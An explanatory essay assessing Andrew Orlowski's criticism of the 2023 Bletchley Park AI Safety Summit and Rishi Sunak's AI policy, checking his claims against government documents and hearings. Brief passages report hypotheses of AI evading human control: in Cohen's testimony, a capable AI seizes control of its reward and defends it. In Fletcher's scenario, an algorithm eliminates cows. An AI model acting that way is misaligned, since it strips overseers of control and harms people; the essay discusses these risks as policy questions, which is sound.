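# Andrew Orlowski's criticism of the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and Rishi Sunak's AI policy

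## June to October 2023: Sunak's plan to lead on AI regulation and Orlowski's first objections

Andrew Orlowski is a British technology journalist and *Daily Telegraph* columnist who in 2023 became a critic of the artificial intelligence (AI) policy of Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister. Its centrepiece was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks. By the end of that year Orlowski was arguing that the government had organised its policy around an imagined machine while neglecting practical problems. His earlier complaint, in June, was mostly about who in Whitehall was regulating AI and how little they knew about it.

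Orlowski (2025), in *About Andrew*, says he worked as a software engineer on "mission critical systems" before helping the technology news site The Register grow from a staff of four to more than forty. He reported from San Francisco for seven of those years. He also contributes regularly to the opinion sites UnHerd and spiked, according to *Andrew Orlowski*, a speaker's biography for the Battle of Ideas debating festival. He was already sceptical about AI in 2017–18, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on the subject and was, by his own account, the only sceptic to do so. When the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, Orlowski (2022), in *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence*, listed some of its false answers, including that Chad begins and ends with the same letter and that the falcon is the fastest marine mammal.

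### The terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on text to predict and produce language. One company's head of policy told a Lords hearing in September 2023 that the training text runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). At the same hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, explained that an LLM's mistakes come from the human writing whose patterns it reconstructs, though people expect a computer to be correct because it works by logic.

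"Frontier AI" was the UK government's 2023 term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which at the time meant the largest LLMs and systems built on them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental work, though definitions vary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 companies were already selling frontier AI and hoped to build AGI. Much of the argument about Sunak's policy concerns how far a government should plan for AGI while it is still learning to deal with frontier AI.

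### From light touch to global watchdog

Sunak's government began 2023 planning very little AI regulation. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, initially, no new law, though they expected to oblige regulators later to take the principles into account. They proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, arguing that a chatbot summarising an article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

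On 24 May Sunak met the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates, according to a timeline at Verdict (2023), which described Sunak as completing a "U-turn". The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, likewise thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" the prime minister into action. Sunak had, however, already discussed existential threats with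 the companies before the statement came out.

On 3 June *The Times* reported, in a story relayed by NDTV, that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Vienna body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. Three days later Sunak flew to Washington with what the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* called a three-pronged "grand plan" for an international summit, the watchdog, and a research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Of these three proposals, the UK Government's formal announcement on 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, included only the summit. It said the summit would take place that autumn and consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and it pointed to a new expert taskforce with £100 million in funding.

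Britain's ability to lead on AI regulation was in doubt from the start. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* noted that American and EU officials had met without the UK in Sweden the month before to discuss AI rules. City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* reported that Sunak told Sky News people would "rightly be worried" when they heard AI's creators compare it to nuclear war, yet he wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

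### The column of 9 June

Orlowski responded in a short column that UnHerd (2023) published two days after the summit announcement. It is the only piece of his on Sunak's AI policy that can be found from June to October 2023.

Orlowski began by recalling that Britain had pioneered the computer, invented packet switching (the method of sending data in small blocks that the internet relies on) and devised the world's most popular microprocessor architecture. Now, he wrote, it wanted to be "a bureaucratic overlord, the chief junketeer". In his view, the political and administrative class thought the country could make a difference by talking about technology rather than creating it. This contrast is a little too simple, because the same government had committed £900 million to computing capacity, including a very large supercomputer, although buying a supercomputer is different from inventing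 one.

Orlowski also argued that the civil service valued communication skills far above technical knowledge. His main example was the AI Council, which advised the government. Its head had a degree in graphic design and advertising and, he wrote, was qualified for the role by having hosted an AI conference the year before. This was a criticism of one appointment, and the council's membership was more technical than the column suggested. Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, had sat on it. The council did not last long enough for the point to matter much. By September Lawrence was telling the Lords about his time there "when it existed".

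Orlowski went through OpenAI's history to question whether the regulatory zeal was justified. In February 2019 the company declined to release its model GPT-2 to the public because it feared a flood of easily made fakes. When GPT-3 came out, OpenAI's researchers warned again, this time about spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. The company still released ChatGPT in November 2022. Orlowski did not state a conclusion, but the harms he chose were ordinary frauds and nuisances. Although he wrote the column ten days after the extinction statement, he did not mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI. He made his argument about an imagined machine later.

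Orlowski did say it was "unclear what the government is actually trying to regulate". This is an unfair description of the white paper, since ministers had said they would regulate uses of AI and had explained how. It fits the June plans much better. An atomic energy inspectorate can count uranium, but nobody in Downing Street had said what a London AI watchdog would inspect, or how its work would fit with a domestic policy that had deliberately avoided regulating the technology itself. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, was broadly sympathetic to Sunak but made a related point months later. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) asked whether a country that had not fully worked out its own position could lead the development of a global one.

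### Copyright

Orlowski also suspected other motives for regulation, citing copyright as an example. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had led a review of the rules for digital technologies. According to Orlowski, Vallance wanted to weaken copyright to help AI companies, so that publishers and artists could no longer refuse to have their work "ingested and reproduced".

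The first half of that is a fair reading. Vallance (2023), in *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, urged the government to enable text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, "for any purpose", including mining of publicly available content covered by intellectual property law. Rights holders would enforce their rights only against what an AI system produced. That is a large loss for a novelist or a newspaper, because they could no longer refuse to let their work be used as input. The word "reproduced" goes further than the review, since Vallance left copyright in force on outputs and asked for better tools to police it.

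Orlowski left out the ministers' reply, also published in March. In *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), they accepted every recommendation but promised something milder on this one. The Intellectual Property Office would bring AI firms and rights holders together to write a code of practice by the summer, and a firm that signed up could expect "a reasonable licence" from a rights holder in return. Vallance's proposal would have made a licence unnecessary. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that the government had already agreed to rethink its own 2022 plan for a broad mining exception after protests from the creative industries. So in June 2023 Orlowski was describing a recommendation that was still open, not settled policy. Ministers had, however, kept the option of legislating if the two sides failed to agree, and the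 dispute over copyright went on for years.

### Wolves and sheep

Orlowski was more generous to Sunak at the end of the column than at the start, allowing that his impulse to control generative AI "might be noble". But he said Sunak and his advisers had "no idea how to do it" and were relying on "self-interested or poorly-equipped" experts. He also criticised the "burgeoning AI ethics community", which he said had been fretting over bias, diversity and representation and was unprepared for ChatGPT. He concluded that nobody should be surprised to hear the wolves agreeing to regulate the sheep.

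Orlowski had evidence for his point about the wolves, at least. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been promoting an agency for AI like the one for atomic energy, and had met Sunak shortly before the prime minister took up the idea, according to *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a news summary on the forum LessWrong. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic warmly endorsed the summit in its announcement. The firms with most at stake were plainly involved early, but this doesn't prove that they wrote the policy, and a government that wants to test a company's models has to talk to the company.

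### Who the government hired

The charge of ignorance is easier to test, because the government published figures on its own AI expertise. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, to chair the new taskforce, which it modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published that day, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, only one of the science and technology department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April.

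Orlowski was right on the day he published, probably more than he knew. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had made much the same point that May when he said there was no one in government "who could get it right".

The taskforce gained expertise quickly, and "poorly-equipped" is the wrong word for the people it recruited. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the research team had more than 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI. By 30 October the figure was 150, according to the taskforce's second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of AGI. The advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio,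 a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Collective years of experience are a crude measure. Ten people with a year each count the same as one person with ten, and being good at testing models doesn't make someone good at drafting rules. Some of the early recruits also left. The AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work, reported that Krueger had returned to academia after six months and that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI whom Hogarth had announced in October, would not be staying on as a research director. The total still rose to 168 years by January 2024, and by that May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

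The charge of being "self-interested" is harder to dismiss, but also harder to prove. Hogarth was an investor. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and supported Vallance on the review that proposed opening copyrighted work to AI firms. He was now one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Hogarth said he wanted to stop AI companies "marking their own homework", but his researchers depended on those companies for access to the models. The department's normal rules on conflicts of interest applied to every appointment, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone broke them. The new experts came largely from the AI companies and the small research world that worried most about catastrophic risk. Orlowski had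 asked for technical knowledge in government, but the people who had it tended to share that worry.

Their purpose was also in question. In the *Spectator* article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) reported a comparison by James Phillips, who said everyone knew the Vaccine Taskforce had to deliver a vaccine, while governments did not even agree on whether AI was a big risk. Phillips's comparison raises the same doubt as Orlowski's "unclear", but from a different angle.

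### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave his fullest answer at the Royal Society six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists could use it to spread destruction, and that criminals could use it for fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. He added that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people call superintelligence. He quoted the extinction statement in full.

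Sunak then softened much of this warning. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the worst outcomes, however unlikely, would be so serious that leaders had to act when the developers themselves were raising the alarm. Much of the rest of the speech was about what AI could improve, from paperwork at benefits tribunals to dementia treatments and nuclear fusion.

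Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He argued that Britain should encourage innovation and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Instead of laws, he announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute. He also proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel, to report on the state of the science, but his plans no longer included the London watchdog.

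Orlowski's June column had mocked a would-be "bureaucratic overlord", but by October Sunak was declining to regulate. Sunak more or less agreed with him on the central point, that the government did not understand the technology well enough to write rules for it. Sunak thought the remedy was to build a laboratory inside the state.

Other critics of the speech wanted nearly the opposite of what Orlowski did. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's account of how little we know "overly bleak" and argued that lawmakers had often set rules ahead of a technology, as Europe did for automated data processing in 1995. Matthias Holweg, also at Oxford, thought fears of extinction were misplaced and the present danger was systems that decide who gets a loan or a school place and may repeat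 old biases unnoticed. Orlowski had dismissed these worries as fretting. He shared the academics' impatience with industry advisers, who the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thought had too many conflicts of interest to guide governments. He also shared Mittelstadt's suspicion that AI firms had built their business on other people's copyright. But the academics thought the government was distracted from bias and unfairness, while Orlowski's complaint in June 2023 was that it had stopped making things and did not know what it was regulating.

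## November 2023: what the summit agreed and what Orlowski wrote about it

The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included government leaders and ministers, AI company executives, academics and people from civil society. China sent a delegation. Sunak had defended the invitation in his speech the week before.

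The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction narrowed the summit's focus in advance to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems.

The programme was somewhat wider. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) timetable listed eight roundtables on the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do about them. Three of the risk roundtables covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and inequality. The day ended with a panel on AI in education.

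The UK government published the chairs' summaries the same evening as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, concluded that "Current models do not present an existential risk". They thought it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out. They suggested that pausing some frontier development might be suitable.

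Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the session on society, which used the word "existential" differently, for the threat that AI already posed to democracy, human rights and equality. The misuse session judged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers. The session chaired by Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, concluded that companies' safety policies did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. Sunak had said six days earlier that Britain would not rush to do so. The government added that it was publishing the notes as chair of the meeting, not as its own policy.

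### The Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

The countries at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The text (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023) has ten paragraphs, and the first two are mostly about the benefits of AI. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They note that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and they hope to use it for public services, food security and clean energy.

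The third paragraph of the Declaration covers present harms. The signatories accept that AI poses "significant risks" in those same parts of daily life. The Declaration's only mention of bias, privacy and fairness is in a sentence where the signatories just welcome other people's efforts and agree on the need to address these and other issues, including human rights, transparency, accountability and data protection. They add a sentence on manipulated and deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important".

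The fourth paragraph moves on to frontier AI, in which the signatories include some narrower systems that could do harm. They worry about deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do something other than what people intended. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mention disinformation again. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence", although Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in full the week before.

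In the fifth paragraph, the signatories resolve to work together on "the broad range of risks", which would include present risks, and agree that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. On frontier AI they go a little further, resolving to intensify their cooperation to understand the risks and "as appropriate act".

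The sixth paragraph covers the role of companies, academics and civil society, and help for developing countries. It is the only paragraph after the third that does not mention frontier AI. In the seventh, the signatories say that developers of frontier systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourage openness about plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The eighth sets an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to deal with them, which may differ between countries. In the last two paragraphs, the signatories promise to support a research network, continue their dialogue and meet again in 2024.

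The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to little. It uses the word "resolve" four times, each time in a promise to cooperate, support research or keep talking. It sets no budget, inspections or penalties, and a government could sign it without passing a law. The United States and China probably would not both have accepted a more binding text on the first day. The declaration gives more space to frontier AI than to present harms, which get about a paragraph, with scattered references to inclusion and inequality elsewhere. New Zealand joined the 28 countries and the EU as a signatory in October 2024.

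### Testing, a scientific report and more summits

Sunak met a smaller group on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China had signed the Declaration the day before but was not in this group.

The summit's documents differ on how much countries and companies agreed. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government wrote that they had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement from the session is softer. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in the ability to test models, and recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place, both before and after release. According to the summary, the companies would support "appropriate" independent testing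 of their next models. The participants did not settle what should happen if a model did badly, or give any government the power to stop a release. Sunak described the agreement fairly accurately that evening when he said governments should "ideally" be testing models before companies release them.

The first task of Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to get its tests ready for the models due in 2024. The institute had agreed to work with a planned American counterpart and with the government of Singapore.

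The second result was a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Donelan's department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the taskforce's advisers, to chair the writing group, which a panel representing the participating countries would advise. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full in-person summit a year later.

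The summit adopted none of the harder proposals, which would have placed burdens on the companies, and participants put them off to those meetings. Several participants wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. One proposed that, in certain circumstances, a model should be presumed dangerous until its developer proved it safe to deploy. Others wanted governments to test models during training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure.

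### The money

Ministers also announced practical measures, most of which had little to do with safety. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from a British campaign group on data governance, lists them:

- £100 million for AI in life sciences and healthcare, which Sunak announced in his speech of 26 October;
- £118 million for AI skills;
- an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, which Britain was funding jointly with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners;
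- new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, which ministers said would make British AI computing 30 times more powerful;
- a government chatbot to help people pay taxes and get at their pensions, according to a report in the *Telegraph*, Orlowski's own newspaper.

The skills and health money alone came to £218 million, more than twice the £100 million the government had used to launch its frontier AI taskforce. So ministers were funding ordinary uses of AI while they talked about catastrophe. But this spending was meant to spread AI rather than deal with the harm it does, and nothing on the list was for people whom an automated system had treated unfairly.

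### Sunak interviews Musk

On the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Musk on stage for about 50 minutes at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. The invited audience was mostly business people, and the event was not shown live on television, as The Irish News' *AI will mean no work if not wanted* (2023) noted. Skeptic magazine later published a transcript, and its editors promised only minor edits. However, the transcript lacks at least one passage that reporters heard, in which Musk warned that a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere" and asked for an off switch.

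Sunak opened by repeating a compliment from Bill Gates to Musk, then asked why people needed to worry about AI. Musk expected AI to be good on balance but thought the chance of it going badly was above zero. He compared government to the referee in a sports match and said he agreed with the vast majority of the regulations his companies faced. Sunak asked whether governments could build expertise fast enough, a doubt Orlowski had raised in June. Musk thought it would help if a government understood the technology well enough to warn the public, even without firm rules or enforcement powers. Sunak replied that "hopefully we can do better than that."

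Sunak then asked Musk whether Britain should be engaging with China and whether it could trust the Chinese. Inviting China had been "not an easy decision", Sunak said, and many people had criticised him for it. Musk called the invitation essential. He said the most common objection he heard to any regulation of AI was that China would ignore it and take the lead, and that Chinese leaders had taken the subject seriously when he raised it with them that year. He did not really answer the question about trust. Sunak was pleased that China had signed the same communiqué as everyone else, and did not mention its absence from that day's agreement on testing.

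Sunak's exchange with Musk about jobs got the most attention. Sunak said that people asked him about their jobs more than about any other AI topic. He said AI was already creating work and helping people do their jobs better, and that good schools and retraining would let them keep up. Musk told him that "there will come a point where no job is needed", that people would work only for personal satisfaction, and that everyone would have a "universal high income".

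The Independent reported that Sunak had "clashed" with Musk and that the prediction embarrassed a prime minister whose party wanted more Britons in work. The prediction may well have been embarrassing, but the transcript shows no clash. Sunak called universal high income "a nice phrase" and said part of his job was to help people through the change. The London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins* better describes the exchange as Sunak trying to steer Musk towards a reassuring answer and not getting one.

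Sunak's most concrete example was his government's website. He imagined someone who has lost a passport five hours before a flight telling the site, and AI walking them through what to do. When he asked Musk what excited him, Musk named AI tutors and AI friends, including for one of his sons, who found it hard to make friends. Sunak called this surprising and worth reflecting on.

Sunak was a very gentle interviewer. Ebrahimi (2023), in *Elon Musk warns of a future where no job is needed*, wrote of "softball questions" and recorded that Sunak called Musk a "brilliant innovator and technologist". *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an Institute for Government piece otherwise kind to the summit, called the conversation "oddly deferential". Sunak even deferred to Musk, the owner of an AI company, on whether inviting China had been right. Still, he did ask about jobs and state capacity,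 and Musk's answers were not the ones a government press office would have written.

### What Orlowski wrote

Orlowski was due to speak in the session "What Are the Limits of AI?" at the Battle of Ideas festival in London on 28 October, four days before the summit. There is no known column by him from October or November 2023 on the text of the Declaration or the Musk conversation. He wrote two columns in late November, one of which mentions the summit in passing.

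Both columns were about OpenAI. On 17 November its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Orlowski's first column, for UnHerd (2023) on 21 November, was about money. He saw OpenAI's structure, in which the board of a non-profit controlled a commercial business, as a compromise between "piety and profit", and thought only one of the two could win. He argued that rising interest rates had already ended the manias for cryptocurrency and other fashions, so investors badly needed AI to succeed and did not want to look closely at what they were buying. Effective altruism, he suggested, might have "outlived its usefulness for the capitalist class".

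Orlowski's second column came five days later, by which time almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave and Altman was back. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (Orlowski, 2023) is about a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, part of which gives priority to risks from AI. Orlowski described it as a cross between the conspiracy cult QAnon and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. He argued that its members gain status by competing to imagine the worst catastrophe, usually one involving a "Terminator-style" AI. In his view, the movement had lost at OpenAI but kept its hold on governments because of the money behind it. He cited an estimate that donors close to the movement had $46 billion and gave away one per cent of it a year, which would be about $460 million. He also wrote, without giving a source, that the movement had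 paid for dozens of political advisers in the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party.

Orlowski wrote that effective altruists "were able to hijack" the Bletchley summit, citing the *Politico* reporter Laurie Clarke. In the passage he quoted, Clarke made the milder claim that sympathetic government advisers, together with Sunak's close contact with the heads of AI companies, had "helped push" existential risk up the British agenda. That fits the government's decision to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. "Hijack" implies that somebody took the summit away from the people running it, but Sunak had chosen this subject himself and defended it in public. Orlowski's claim also fits poorly with the summit's Declaration, which never uses the word "existential".

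Orlowski put the chance that "a dysfunctional product like ChatGPT" posed an existential risk at nil. Participants in the Bletchley session on loss of control had said almost the same thing about the models of the day. He disagreed with them about the systems that companies might build later, but he offered no argument about those in this column beyond calling the danger science fiction.

Orlowski also had a moral objection. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had argued that people should give weight to the welfare of those not yet born. Orlowski thought this often turned into "astonishing indifference to human suffering in the here and now", and he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described history's catastrophes as "mere ripples" beside existential risks. A person can care about future people without neglecting living ones. This objection was the closest Orlowski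 came that month to arguing that imagined dangers were displacing real ones, and he did not name a practical problem that the summit had overlooked.

In his last paragraph, Orlowski criticised the politicians and officials, who he thought should have dismissed the whole scenario but instead "fell into line". He asked how "inattentive and vacuous" they must be to have followed a cult so far.

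## December 2023: Orlowski's argument that politicians had accepted a fiction

Orlowski developed his charge against the politicians in a 28 December essay for spiked, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* He wrote that the policy elites had spent the year immersed in "a giant work of collaborative science fiction" (Orlowski, 2023).

Orlowski argued that AGI does not exist and may never exist, yet politicians had held summits and drafted rules as if they were saving everyone from it just in time. Meanwhile, he said, potholes were spreading, NHS waiting lists were growing and Britain no longer generated enough electricity for itself. He attributed the politicians' behaviour partly to status, calling fear of killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people" and saying that anyone in government who doubted it had no career prospects there. He also blamed rich effective altruists, who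 he said had paid to make a fringe idea respectable.

These claims are independent of each other. Preparing for AGI might cost very little even if AGI is impossible, and a government could spend too long on AGI and neglect the hospitals even if it is possible. Who paid for the research doesn't determine whether AGI is possible or how much of the government's time it deserves.

Hardly anyone disputed that AGI did not exist in 2023. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, told the BBC in July that many of the warnings concerned models that "don't currently exist" (Fortune, 2023). The disagreement was over Orlowski's claim that AGI "may never exist", which he supported with little beyond the fact that LLMs invent things. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told MPs in January that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors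 and a sticking plaster. He still thought AI might match people this century, because he knew of no law that would stop it. The failures of one year's products are weak evidence about what later ones will do.

### Katherine Fletcher and the cows

Orlowski's first example of a politician who had accepted the fiction was Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP on the Commons science committee. He wrote that in March she had speculated about a "sentient and invincible computer" that might decide to kill every cow on the planet.

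Fletcher did talk about cows, though on 22 February. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), also supports Orlowski's description of the BT, Microsoft and Google witnesses as baffled. Hugh Milward of Microsoft said twice that he did not know what a "long-term planning algorithm" was.

But Orlowski altered Fletcher's words. She had said people were about to create something with an interest in surviving "that we cannot necessarily read", and he replaced "read" with "[stop]". This turned a remark about how hard it is to see inside such a system into one about invincibility. He then joined it to her later question about whether anyone would know how to stop such a program "short of pulling every server out of the wall", and mocked her for imagining a machine that could copy itself everywhere but not survive being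 unplugged. But her question was about how hard it would be to unplug it everywhere.

The cows came from an example that Fletcher said others had put to the committee. In it, someone tells a very clever algorithm to cure climate change, and it works out that cows are a major cause and gets rid of them through its control of the firms that make their feed. She called this "a very small subsection of a very exciting field" and asked whether regulators should treat such systems differently. The conversation was odd, but she was asking about an unlikely risk, not predicting that it would happen.

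She had probably learned of the subject four weeks earlier, when Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Cohen compared training an AI to training an animal with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to please its owner, and a bear would just take the bag of treats. He argued that a system much more capable than people might likewise seize control of whatever rewards it, then use all the energy it could get to protect that control. He said the danger was limited to systems that make long-term plans, and that governments could ban those without restricting most useful AI. Orlowski needed to answer this argument above all, but he did not mention it.

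### Matt Clifford's two years

Orlowski next quoted Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, as warning in June that we had "two years to save the world". In Verdict's account of Clifford's TalkTV interview, that phrase is the reporter's. Clifford said the models he expected in two years could pose threats, such as bioweapons or cyber-attacks, that "could kill many humans – not all humans". He put the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

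Clifford objected to the headlines almost at once. According to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*, he said they did not reflect his views, and he wrote on Twitter that there was "a lot of nuance here". Orlowski repeated the headline six months later without mentioning Clifford's objection.

In the same tweet, Clifford still called the short- and long-term risks real and urgent. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quotes him as saying that "right now we don't" know how to control the models.

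He explained his reasoning to MPs a week after the summit, in a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that more money made models more capable, but that even their makers could not predict what a new one could do. He thought the risk from existing models was "relatively low". One can doubt his extrapolation from investment, but he gave no date for the end of the world.

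### The strategy of 2021

Orlowski cited the National AI Strategy of September 2021 to show how quickly the government had panicked. He wrote that the strategy dealt with existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages because the government had "sensibly concluded" that AI was not very likely to harm us.

The length of a passage cannot show that ministers thought the risk was small, and Orlowski quoted no sentence in which they said so. The strategy said that the government took the long-term risk of AGI with aims unlike our own seriously. Orlowski is right that the risk was a low priority in 2021 and a very high one by the summer of 2023. But ministers had given an existing concern higher priority, which is a less dramatic change than a sudden conversion by "tech-bro advisers".

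A former Downing Street adviser gave a different account of how this worry reached government. Writing in The Spectator a week before the summit, he described himself as one of the "weirdos and misfits" recruited by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He said his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, some of whom were frightened of what they were building and thought superintelligence was much closer than their employers said publicly. This is one man's memory, and he was defending the summit, but it suggests that officials heard about the danger from the people building AI as well as from philosophers funded by wealthy donors.

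### GPT-4 as a doctor

As evidence that LLMs were overrated, Orlowski wrote that Stanford research had found that GPT-4 was wrong 59 per cent of the time in real clinical situations and gave "potentially lethal advice" seven per cent of the time.

Both figures come from Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?*, a preliminary report from March 2023. The researchers took 64 questions that doctors had once sent to a Stanford service, which answered them by analysing the records of similar patients. One question was whether peak blood glucose differs between patients on ibuprofen and those on paracetamol. The researchers put the questions to GPT-4 and asked twelve clinicians to compare its answers with the service's. The clinicians also judged whether any part of an answer was "so incorrect as to cause patient harm", though no patient received the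 advice.

The clinicians' ratings agreed with the known answer in 41 per cent of cases, and Orlowski seems to have counted all the rest as wrong. But in 29 per cent of cases the clinicians could not tell whether the answers agreed, so the answers disagreed in only about 30 per cent. The clinicians considered 93 per cent of responses safe, and the seven per cent is the remainder. The researchers said these answers counted as harmful mainly because they contained invented citations. Orlowski himself chose the word "lethal", though a false reference could certainly mislead a doctor.

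The full paper, *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (Dash, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), came out in April, eight months before his essay. Twelve physicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 66 questions, and the results were decided by majority vote. No answer was judged harmful by a majority. Most of the physicians thought GPT-4 agreed with the service on 13 questions and disagreed on 15. On three, most could not tell, and on the other 35 there was no majority. The service's own answers sometimes rested on small numbers of patients at one hospital, so a different answer was not necessarily wrong.

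Orlowski could have accurately written that GPT-4 clearly matched the known answer on only a fifth of the questions and made up references in nine of its replies. Those results would have been a good reason not to replace doctors with it.

Those results are now old, and newer ones are mixed. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with tests from 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 real requests by doctors for specialist advice. Following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

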